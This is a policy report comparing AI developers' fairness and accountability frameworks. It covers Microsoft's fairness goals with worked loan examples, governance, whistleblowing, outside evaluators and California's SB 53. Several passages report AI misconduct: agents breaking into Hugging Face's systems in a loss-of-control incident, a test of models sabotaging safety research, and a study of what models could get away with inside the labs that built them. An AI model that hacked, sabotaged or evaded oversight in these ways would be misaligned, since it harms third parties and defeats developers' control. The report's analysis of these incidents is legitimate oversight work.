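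Suppose the bank's speech tool gets 97 percent of words right for most callers and 70 percent for callers with a particular accent. The team has set a minimum of 90 percent and a maximum gap of 5 points. The team collects more recordings and retrains the model, which raises the lower figure to 88 percent, but the tool still misses both targets.

The team then notices that half of the recordings with this accent come from noisy places, while the other callers nearly always ring from quiet rooms. The figures, which are invented, look like this:

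| Callers | Quiet room | Noisy place | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most callers | 97% | 87% | 97% |
| Callers with the accent | 93% | 83% | 88% |

At the same noise level, the gap is 4 points, so noise explains more than half of the overall difference. Microsoft gives background noise as an example of a justifiable factor, and the team could record it as one. But people who call from a warehouse would still get poor transcripts, and a model trained on noisier recordings might help them.

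Microsoft does not explain how to tell a justifiable factor from an excuse. Its other example is image resolution in facial recognition. If a camera captured dark skin badly, the poor images would technically explain the gap, but the people in them would have good reason to call the system unfair.

F1 does not forbid the team from releasing the tool at 88 percent, as long as it tells customers about the shortfall. The callers may never see that notice. The duty is somewhat stronger after release. If a system stops meeting its targets, the team must consult its reviewers, then develop and carry out a plan to close the gap.

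### F2: who gets a loan

F2 covers systems that directly affect who gets resources or opportunities in finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare. The steps are similar to F1's, but the team compares how often each group gets the loan or the job. The team sets a maximum difference between those rates but no minimum level of accuracy. A bank that chose borrowers by lottery and lent to 40 percent of each group would therefore satisfy F2, but it would break the Standard's separate rule that a system must solve the problem it is for.

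F1 and F2 can conflict even when a tool makes no mistakes. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups apply for a loan, and 50 in group A and 30 in group B would repay it. A perfectly accurate tool approves exactly those people, so there is no accuracy gap under F1. But it approves 50 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B, which is a gap of 20 percentage points under F2.

The bank can close that gap only by making mistakes:

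| Approvals in A and B | Mistakes in group A | Mistakes in group B | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 30 | None | None | 20 points |
| 30 and 30 | Refuses 20 people who would repay | None | None |
| 50 and 50 | None | Lends to 20 people who would not repay | None |
| 40 and 40 | Refuses 10 people who would repay | Lends to 10 people who would not repay | None |

Each way of closing the gap causes at least 20 mistakes. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved the general result in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. If a tool approves two groups at the same rate, their error rates must add up to at least the difference between the shares of each group that would repay. At least one group's error rate must therefore be at least half that difference, which is 10 percent here. Narrowing the gap without closing it lowers the minimum number of mistakes but doesn't eliminate them.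 With a gap of 5 points, the bank would still make at least 15.

The last row of the table also shows how much the result depends on which measure the team chooses. With 40 approvals in each group, the tool is 90 percent accurate for both, so a team that measured only overall accuracy would report no gap under F1 or F2. But all the mistakes in group A are refusals of people who would have repaid, and all the mistakes in group B are approvals of loans that will go bad.

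Some researchers think a gap like the perfect tool's isn't a sign of unfairness. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) objects to requiring equal approval rates because that would rule out a perfectly accurate tool, which "can hardly be considered discriminatory". This argument is strong if repayment is all that matters, but weaker if fewer people in group B can repay because banks refused their parents mortgages. An accurate tool would then pass an old injustice on to another generation. Lending to people who can't repay is a poor remedy, however, because a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than one who was refused.

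F2 has a practical advantage because the bank can count its approvals. It cannot fully measure accuracy, since it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) says that many legal and professional frameworks compare approval rates because this doesn't require known outcomes. The paper recommends first checking whether the groups' underlying rates differ, so that people know what they will give up by equalizing approvals. F2 does not include this check.

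### When the tool makes mistakes

No real lending tool is perfect, and when a tool is imperfect, different measures of equal service also conflict with each other. A team could adopt any of these measures under F1.

The table compares two tools on the same applicants. Both approve 40 of the 50 people in group A who would repay and 24 of the 30 people in group B who would repay, so they wrongly refuse 20 percent of them in each group.

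| | Tool 1, group A | Tool 1, group B | Tool 2, group A | Tool 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 50 | 30 | 50 | 38 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 80% | 80% | 80% | 63% |
| Share of non-payers wrongly approved | 20% | 9% | 20% | 20% |

Tool 1's approvals are equally reliable in both groups, but someone who would not repay is more than twice as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B. Tool 2 makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both groups, but its approvals are less reliable in group B, so the bank would lose more money on loans to that group and might charge it higher interest.

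No better design could equalise all three figures while the tool still makes mistakes. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with a formula, which in terms of loans is:

FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group who would repay, and PPV is the share of approved applicants who would repay. Among applicants who would repay, FNR is the share the tool refuses. Among those who would not, FPR is the share it approves. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but p differs, FPR must differ. For tool 1, the formula gives an FPR of 20 percent in group A and about 9 percent in group B.

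Chouldechova was studying COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right about the figures. Among the 6,150 defendants in the data, all from one Florida county, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants had reoffended, so a tool could not be fair in both senses.

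Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a similar result for tools that give a probability instead of a yes or no. They set three conditions:

- A score means the same in each group, so that of the people given a 70 percent chance of repaying, 70 percent do repay.
- People who would repay get the same average score in each group.
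- People who would not repay get the same average score in each group.

A tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same underlying rate. The perfect lending tool meets them, and its only problem is that it approves the groups at different rates. Even coming close to all three requires a nearly perfect tool or groups with nearly the same underlying rate.

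The result also applies to human judgement, so a bank could not avoid the conflict by giving the decisions back to its loan officers. It could reduce the conflict by predicting better or by changing the product. If longer repayment periods let 40 people in group B repay instead of 30, the gap in approvals would halve with no extra mistakes.

### Who settles the trade-off

Microsoft acknowledges these conflicts in both F1 and F2 of the Standard, warning that reducing gaps may appear to affect a system's performance and that "it is seldom clear how to make such tradeoffs". It tells teams to consult their attorney about the approach, including how to identify and document the trade-offs.

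The lending team could therefore comply by setting its maximum gap at 25 points, which the perfect tool would meet unchanged, or by setting it at 5 points and redesigning the tool to approve more people in group B. It could also keep the 5-point target, miss it, and record the difference in repayment as a justifiable factor, because Microsoft does not say whether such a difference counts.

Leaving the choice open is reasonable, since no single rule would suit both loan decisions and cancer tests. Chouldechova thinks equal rates suit hiring or university admissions but are hard to justify for predicting crime. She also stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, which statistics alone cannot settle.

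Giving lawyers such a large part in the decision is harder to defend. The team needs a lawyer, partly because discrimination law may limit how a tool can use group membership, but a company's lawyer is there to protect the company. A choice that keeps Microsoft out of court might still be bad for the applicants. Legal advice is also usually confidential. Customers should learn from the published information what gap remains and which factors account for it, but the team does not have to publish the alternatives it rejected. Microsoft could have required teams to publish a short statement of which kind of fairness a product aims for and why.

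### F3: stereotypes and missing people

F3 covers systems that describe or depict people, cultures or society. Such a system might stereotype people by drawing every cleaner as a woman from one ethnic group, demean them by labelling their photograph with an insult, or erase wheelchair users by showing them only when asked.

The team must list the groups at risk, plan and carry out an evaluation, rethink the design to reduce the risks, and tell customers about those risks. But the team does not have to set release criteria, so no result counts as a failure. Microsoft recommends that teams reduce whatever risks they can, and explains that methods for this kind of harm were less advanced than those for F1 and F2.

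Fairness targets would also be hard to choose. If 85 percent of a country's engineers are men, an image generator that draws engineers as men 85 percent of the time matches the workforce, while one that does so half the time shows girls that they could become engineers. Drawing men every time is worse than either, and a team could at least have set a limit to rule that out.

### What the other documents say about fairness

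Google's original AI Principles had a separate principle on avoiding "unfair bias". It named the characteristics that concerned the company most: race, ethnicity, gender, nationality, income, sexual orientation, ability, and political or religious belief. Google also admitted that fair and unfair bias are not always simple to tell apart, and that the distinction differs between cultures.

Google rewrote its AI principles in 2025, removing its pledge on weapons and putting unfair bias in the same sentence as other harms. *Avoid unfair bias in AI systems*, a record from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, shows that in September 2026 Google committed to "rigorous design, testing, monitoring, and safeguards" to reduce harmful outcomes and avoid unfair bias.

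The new text improves on the old principle on bias in one respect, by mentioning testing and monitoring, but it no longer specifies whom to protect. The old principle included the word "income", which someone could have cited if they found that a Google product worked badly for poorer users. Both versions state a value without setting a measure of bias or a limit on it.

Amazon and IBM also treat fairness mainly as a value. Amazon lists it among the dimensions of responsible AI and describes it as considering the effects on different groups. It also publishes service cards for some of its AI products, which cover fairness, intended uses and limits. IBM names fairness as one of its pillars of trustworthy AI. In 2018 it released AI Fairness 360, a free toolkit for measuring and reducing bias. The toolkit could calculate the gaps in the loan example, but a developer would still have to decide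 which gap matters and how large a gap is acceptable.

| Document | What it contains on fairness | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, 2022, F1 and F2 | Tests for each group, a maximum gap that the team sets, disclosure to customers | Testable duty |
| Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, 2022, F3 | Evaluation and disclosure, without targets | Testable duty to evaluate, but no standard to meet |
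| Microsoft's AI principles | Treat all people fairly | Value |
| Google's AI Principles, before 2025 | Avoid unfair bias, with a list of characteristics | Value |
| Google's AI Principles, since 2025 | Avoid unfair bias through design, testing and monitoring | Value |
| Amazon's responsible AI dimensions | Consider effects on different groups | Value |
| IBM's pillars of trustworthy AI | Treat people equitably | Value |
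| Google's Secure AI Framework | No control that compares groups | Nothing |
| Frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI | No threshold for bias | Nothing |

Even with Microsoft, outsiders can only partly check whether the company meets its duty. If a product's documentation mentions no differences between groups, they cannot tell whether the team found none or never looked for any.

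### How much companies measure and publish

Microsoft's 2026 Transparency Report discusses languages and regions at length. For example, the company helped launch a public ranking of speech recognition systems that covers 39 African languages, and it adapted open models to Chichewa, Inuktitut and Māori. This work is directly relevant to F1's aim, because people get poor service from a tool that barely handles their language.

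The report has much less on other differences between people. Microsoft added benchmarks for "fair representation of people" to its internal testing platform, in line with F3, but gives no scores. Copilot Cowork, its office agent, refuses to profile people by protected characteristics. Systems that could seriously affect someone's life opportunities, such as those that prioritise access to healthcare, go to Sensitive Use review. About 10 percent of the custom customer systems reviewed this way in the year to June 2026 were for financial services.

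Microsoft does not report how any product performed for different demographic groups. Such figures fit best in product documentation, since F1.9 requires Microsoft to give them to customers, but an annual summary could have included how many products missed their fairness targets and how many of those went on sale anyway. The report also does not explain what happened to F1 to F3 in the redesigned Standard.

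Other developers publish little comparable information. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) checked which benchmark results developers had reported for seven prominent models released in 2025. Almost all the developers reported results on shared tests of ability in subjects such as mathematics and coding, but most results for tests of responsible AI were missing.

The fairness test on the list was BBQ, a set of questions from 2021 that test whether a model relies on stereotypes. A typical question might describe an old man and a young man trying to book a taxi with an app, and ask which of them found it difficult. If the text gives no clue, the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. At most two of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral 3 Large, had a published BBQ result. Gemini 3, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 had no published results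 on any of the responsible AI tests, and GPT-5.2's only result was on a test of resistance to misuse.

Stanford HAI points out that the companies do test their models internally, and that fairness is hard to score because the right measure depends on the use. That is a good reason not to rank models by a single number, but it does not explain why companies publish so few numbers of any kind. A good BBQ score would also be weak evidence that the bank's lending tool is fair, because a model can avoid stereotypes when answering test questions and still score applicants from one district too low.

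According to the same report, a bank should compare both approval rates and error rates across groups before it uses a credit model, and record what it finds. This comparison would reveal the conflict in the loan example, though the bank would still have to resolve it. The standardised data needed to track fairness from year to year does not exist, so nobody can say with confidence whether AI models as a whole are becoming fairer.

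Improving a model in one respect can also make it less fair. Stanford HAI cites studies in which training that improved privacy reduced fairness, which a company measuring only privacy would miss.

### Ideological neutrality

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that addresses a different kind of bias. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and it gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that should not shape their answers. It also cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures.

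In October 2025 OpenAI published a test for political bias with about 500 questions on 100 topics. In November Anthropic published one that poses the same request from opposing political sides and compares the answers. The order gave both companies a commercial reason to publish these tests, but they may have had others, since many users dislike being lectured by a chatbot.

The order cannot explain every change in wording. Google dropped its list of characteristics in February 2025, five months before Trump signed it.

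Political neutrality is part of fairness, and Google's old list included political belief. But a model could treat both parties' arguments evenly and still transcribe speech in one accent badly. The order may also make work under F3 riskier. If a team adjusts its image generator so that some engineers are women, it may see the change as correcting a stereotype, while an official could see it as promoting an ideology. The historical cases are easier to judge because a picture of a real person can be factually wrong.

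### Whether a document about catastrophe should cover bias

Developers have a good defence for leaving bias out of their frontier safety frameworks. The frameworks address sudden harm on an enormous scale, while bias usually causes harm gradually, through many ordinary decisions, and a company can often correct it after release. People who test whether a model could help make a pathogen are probably not the right people to test a lending tool. If a framework covered every harm, its strictest rules might lose some force. Microsoft shows that the division can work, because its Standard covers what its frontier framework leaves out.

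Critics can reply that the division works only if a second document exists. Google has only a sentence about unfair bias. Anthropic relies largely on its Usage Policy, which mainly restricts what customers may do with its models. OpenAI's Model Spec does not commit the company to measuring differences between groups. None of the three has published anything like F1 or F2, with a limit on the gap between groups and a duty to tell customers when a product exceeds it.

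This omission is more serious when a model is widely used. Suppose banks use one company's model to screen 10 million loan applicants a year from a particular group, and its rate of wrongful refusals is 2 percentage points higher for them than for other people. Each year, an extra 200,000 people would be refused loans they would have repaid. No frontier framework would cover this harm, because it is spread over many people and no single refusal is a catastrophe.

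The reply is overstated if it means that companies without such a document do nothing. Anthropic's main safety policy has no threshold for bias, yet Claude Opus 4.5 had more published results on responsible AI tests than any other model in Stanford HAI's comparison. But Anthropic could stop publishing such results without breaking a promise. A developer could fix this without changing its frontier framework, by committing in a page or two to test each new model for differences between groups and publish the results, including the bad ones.

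## Accountability: who decides, who checks and who can object

Every framework leaves some choices open, such as how many wrong doses a medical tool may record or how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Someone at the company has to make these choices, often while colleagues are waiting to sell the product.

### Following a decision through Microsoft

Suppose a Microsoft team wants to build a tool that ranks hospital patients by how urgently they need an appointment. Under the 2022 Responsible AI Standard, the team starts with goal A1, the Impact Assessment, by filling in a template from the Office of Responsible AI, the central group that oversees the company's rules. The team's own division decides who must approve the completed assessment.

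Goal A2 is a screen for riskier products. The team checks whether the tool is a Restricted Use, a category with its own requirements, or a Sensitive Use. Microsoft treats a use as sensitive if foreseeable use or misuse could:

- seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict people's human rights

Ranking patients could affect their health and their opportunities, so the team must report the tool to the Office and follow any extra requirements from its review. The team must also repeat the screen at least once a year.

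Microsoft's risk screen depends on how a team describes its own product. A team building a tool that ranks patients might think of it as a scheduling aid, answer every prompt honestly and never mention that patients at the bottom of the list could wait for months. Microsoft has since added quality controls to the questionnaire that sorts products by risk, and these might catch such an omission.

Goal A5 in Microsoft's 2022 text requires the team to identify who will operate, oversee and control the system, and to design it so that they can do so. A nurse in charge of the list must be able to interpret a ranking, know when and how to override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

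The team then tests a near-final version in realistic conditions. For example, it might plant ten wrong rankings during a busy shift and count how many the nurses correct. If they caught only four, having a nurse check the list would be a weak safeguard. But if another company builds the screen that nurses use, Microsoft only has to give that company guidance on designing and testing it.

The nurse can move a patient up the list, but she cannot retrain the model or take the tool off the market. Microsoft makes those decisions, and its Responsible AI Council sits above the product teams and the Office. Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead the Council, which holds oversight meetings every quarter. Its members are corporate vice presidents from all areas of the business, including sales. Responsible AI leaders also regularly meet the board's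 Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. Microsoft says these meetings are meant to give "visibility" into progress and inform wider discussions of strategy and risk. It does not mention a power to veto a product.

### What the review figures show

Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI releases in the year to June 2026. The Council meets quarterly, which would mean more than 600 reviews per meeting, so people much lower in the company must make nearly all the decisions.

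The Sensitive Use team handled more than 450 cases that year, out of over 1,900 since 2019. Nearly 30 percent were custom systems for particular customers, and about a fifth of those, roughly 28 cases, were for healthcare and life sciences. The hospital tool would therefore not be very unusual.

Microsoft does not report how many products it refused, delayed or changed after these reviews. A low number of refusals could mean that teams fixed problems early because they expected a review, or that reviewers approved almost anything. Microsoft's case studies describe individual products that teams changed, and in 2022 it retired its emotion-reading features, so its rules can lead it to withdraw features. But Microsoft chooses which cases to publish, so readers would learn more from the total numbers of products approved, approved after changes and refused. Microsoft could publish these totals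 without revealing any customer's secrets.

### Who can approve or stop a frontier model

At Anthropic, experts draft a Risk Report on the dangers of the company's models and the measures against them, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release should go ahead.

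Anthropic sends the decision to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust only after making it. The Trust's members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. The Trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval when choosing outside reviewers. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. Both must approve a Risk Report in advance only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on its rivals' models also being dangerous.

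The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, approves decisions under it, reviews major contracts against it and receives reports of violations. Other organisations might give these roles to different people. The policy does not bar the officer from having commercial duties, and the chief executive has such duties.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework also leaves the final decision to the chief executive or someone they appoint. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders may reject. A safety committee of the board can review the leaders' decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI's board has broader power over a single release than Anthropic's policy gives its board, but it has to step in to use that power.

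Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is vaguer, leaving approval to the appropriate corporate governance bodies, which include internal safety councils. Spreading the decision across councils may keep one executive from forcing a model's approval. But an outsider cannot tell from the framework who makes the final decision, or whether that person also has sales targets.

### Who can object from inside

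Staff often see a problem long before customers or regulators do. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (September 2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them that testing had to move quickly to release the models on time. According to the two employees, OpenAI took no extra precautions in response.

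*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same investigation, adds that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make many of the daily decisions about security. Employees said that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes every concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. The emails seem to have reached the right people, so the failure was probably in how they responded.

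Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) found that some OpenAI staff had raised concerns about security even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. By the end of September 2026, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced model and dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026).

Anthropic has published the most detailed procedure for complaints about its own safety policy:

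- Staff can report a possible breach anonymously or under their own names.
- They can choose who receives the report, and at least one of the executives on offer does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer.
- If the complaint is about that officer, a board member must be among the possible recipients.
- The board gets an update on all reports every quarter. If Anthropic confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly.
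- Anthropic promises to protect people who report from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

In March 2026 Anthropic published an expanded version of its separate reporting policy, which also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. This helps engineers who are unsure what the rules require and reluctant to accuse anyone. However, the main policy does not give complaints about the chief executive the same route to a board member, even though the chief executive shares the final decision on releases.

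Microsoft updated its whistleblower policy and process in the past year, partly to cover concerns about AI. Its Transparency Report does not explain what changed, who receives employees' concerns or how quickly they must respond. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI directs employees who suspect a violation to its Raising Concerns Policy and promises to investigate. Google's code of conduct asks staff to report possible violations and forbids retaliation, but it is a general code for all misconduct.

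These channels are mostly for reporting broken rules and are much less useful to someone who thinks a permitted decision is wrong. Google DeepMind employees who opposed the Pentagon contract had this problem, because the AI Principles no longer banned weapons. The two OpenAI employees might have had it too, if the framework did not specify how closely to monitor a test. Anthropic partly deals with this by showing unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, who can object to the reasoning as well as to breaches.

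### Four kinds of outside check

Companies often say that outsiders have examined their work, but this can mean very different things.

| Check | What outsiders do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Comment on plans or likely harms | Microsoft commissioned human rights assessments of AI in 2018 and 2024 |
| Testing | Try to make a model or its safeguards fail | The UK AI Security Institute tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI |
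| Review of a report | Judge whether the company's evidence supports its conclusions | METR reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports |
| Audit against the framework | Check whether the company did what it promised | Anthropic plans a review of its procedures about once a year |

Testing is the most widely accepted of these. Microsoft worked with ten firms on general risks over the past year, and with eight firms and government institutes on severe ones such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic took part in a METR study of what new models could get away with inside the companies that built them, according to the podcast host Wiblin.

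Test results depend on how much the testers can see. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They could read the full reasoning that Anthropic's models wrote before acting, but not GPT-5's. If GPT-5 had left a file unfinished, the testers would have had less evidence about whether it did so by mistake or deliberately.

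Anthropic has gone furthest in accepting reviews of its reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February 2026 report, drew on five passages that the public could not read, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

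An outside review should bring this kind of disagreement to light. But unless the Trust demands a review, Anthropic has to get one only if the company itself concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for AI research. If it wrongly concluded that a model was still below the threshold, it could avoid the review that might correct the mistake.

Audits against a company's own framework are the least developed. Anthropic's yearly review covers its main procedural commitments but not whether its decisions were good. Such a review could confirm that the right people signed a Risk Report on time even if the report was badly wrong. Microsoft's ISO 42001 certification audit does not check whether the company follows its own Responsible AI Standard.

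On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft did not sign. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it is voluntary. A signatory could probably satisfy it with a very lenient audit.

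### Whether companies can check themselves

Critics of self-assessment argue that people who gain from a release, even honest ones, will tend to find reasons to approve it. An executive who has promised customers a model by June may find reassuring test results more convincing than worrying ones. Anthropic comes close to conceding this in its policy, where it warns that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It publishes a roadmap of safety goals partly to make sure this work gets done.

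The companies reply that outsiders lack the access and speed to do the job. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish some of the relevant information because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. METR's latest review supports the point about speed. It covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July and appeared 113 days later, on 5 November, which is soon enough to correct the record but too late to stop a bad release.

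EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use its internal tools. METR will publish its findings, but Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

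That makes METR's independence very important. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to the company and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or a family member, partner or housemate there, but it does not exclude close friends.

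Gyges is right that the embedded evaluators lack authority. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared them to supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors act for a regulator and a bank cannot dismiss them. In November Amodei proposed that the law should require both embedded evaluators and auditing, which could fix this weakness. But Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR is no meaningful check, because METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold and disclosed how much the company had removed.

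*Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) collects advice that people who have run responsible AI programmes, most of them at Google, often repeat. It offers some evidence for each side. It recommends assessing risk continuously instead of once, which favours insiders because they can look at a product every week. But it also notes that a developer knows how a system was trained, while the organisation using it knows more about its inputs and outputs. In the hospital example, Microsoft's staff might never learn that patients who speak little English keep dropping down the list, whereas a nurse could notice within a month. Insiders at the developer therefore lack some of the access that the companies assume in their reply.

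Insiders sometimes report their own failures. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes a list in which Anthropic admitted finishing one set of tests three days late and failing to design the tests in one domain around the required safety margin. Microsoft's researchers found serious flaws in common methods of red-teaming and in the use of one AI system to grade another. An independent evaluator using those methods would make the same mistakes, so independent evaluations need good tests too.

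The companies' reply is hardest to defend in light of the warnings at OpenAI. The two employees had the access and spotted the problem months in advance, but they could not delay the tests, and the people who could wanted to keep to the release schedule. A company could leave the testing to its own staff and still give the right to postpone a release to someone with nothing to gain from it. Anthropic's Trust is the obvious candidate, but the company's policy does not require the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to ask the Trust before releasing a model if they conclude that its risks are low in themselves.

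## Which commitments the law enforces

Until 2026, a developer that ignored its own safety framework risked little more than bad publicity. California changed this with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Companies still write their own frameworks, but the state can now fine the largest developers for not following theirs.

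### What SB 53 requires

The full set of duties applies to "large frontier developers", which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A smaller company with an equally powerful model must publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents, but doesn't need a framework.

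The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights, and the dangers of models the company uses internally. The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's own threshold for severe harm is much higher, so a company that relied on it alone could overlook dangers that fall under the law.

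A large developer must also:

- publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, including how far outsiders took part
- send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months
- give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to report dangers
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether it followed its framework

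Only the state's attorney general can sue for a breach, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the safeguards themselves. A company could write that it uses outside assessors "where appropriate", and it would be very hard to show that it had broken that commitment. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would not stop a company from dropping a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

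OpenAI and Anthropic keep separate compliance documents, so enforcement also depends on which document a company treats as its legal framework. Breaking a promise that appears only in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may not count as breaking the framework the law requires. The ban on misleading statements is broader because it covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

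### Why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident, and OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 does not clearly fit any of them:

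| Critical safety incident | The break-in |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gets into a model's weights, and a person is hurt or killed | No known injuries |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm | No known injuries, and no sign of $1 billion in damage |
| A developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed | Loss of control, but no known injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and clearly raises catastrophic risk | Open to argument, since the agents were taking a hacking test |

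California said the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the earlier, broader SB 1047, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead of vetoing it in 2024.

Wiener has a point about the threshold. Hundreds of agents attacked another company for about two and a half days, and the state's AI law did not require OpenAI to tell anyone. A government would want to know about a break-in that hurts nobody, as a warning before a worse one.

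### Whether anyone can check that a company followed its framework

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) examines how to put SB 53 into effect. The idea behind the law is that the state trusts companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own practices and disclose their evidence, and government bodies then verify their claims. The study calls the law a critical first step, but concludes that California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also lists choices the state still has to make, such as how detailed frameworks should be.

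Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every model's ability to help with biological weapons before its researchers use the model widely. A team then skips the test for one model to save two weeks. The company writes the summary that goes to the state, and it can redact its public documents to protect trade secrets or security. Outsiders probably wouldn't find out unless an employee spoke up or the attorney general investigated.

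An earlier draft of SB 53 required yearly outside audits, from 2030, of whether developers followed their own protocols, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The final law does not require these audits. According to a later analysis for the California Legislature, amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, made the assessments of internal use confidential, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. SB 53 now protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed the skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

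Since the Carnegie study, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic, another to the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to OpenAI, all of which have a stake in the law. Still, the text of SB 53 supports the study's conclusion, because it does not require any outsider to routinely compare a company's framework with what the company did.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and its final amendments on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amended act uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as SB 53. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

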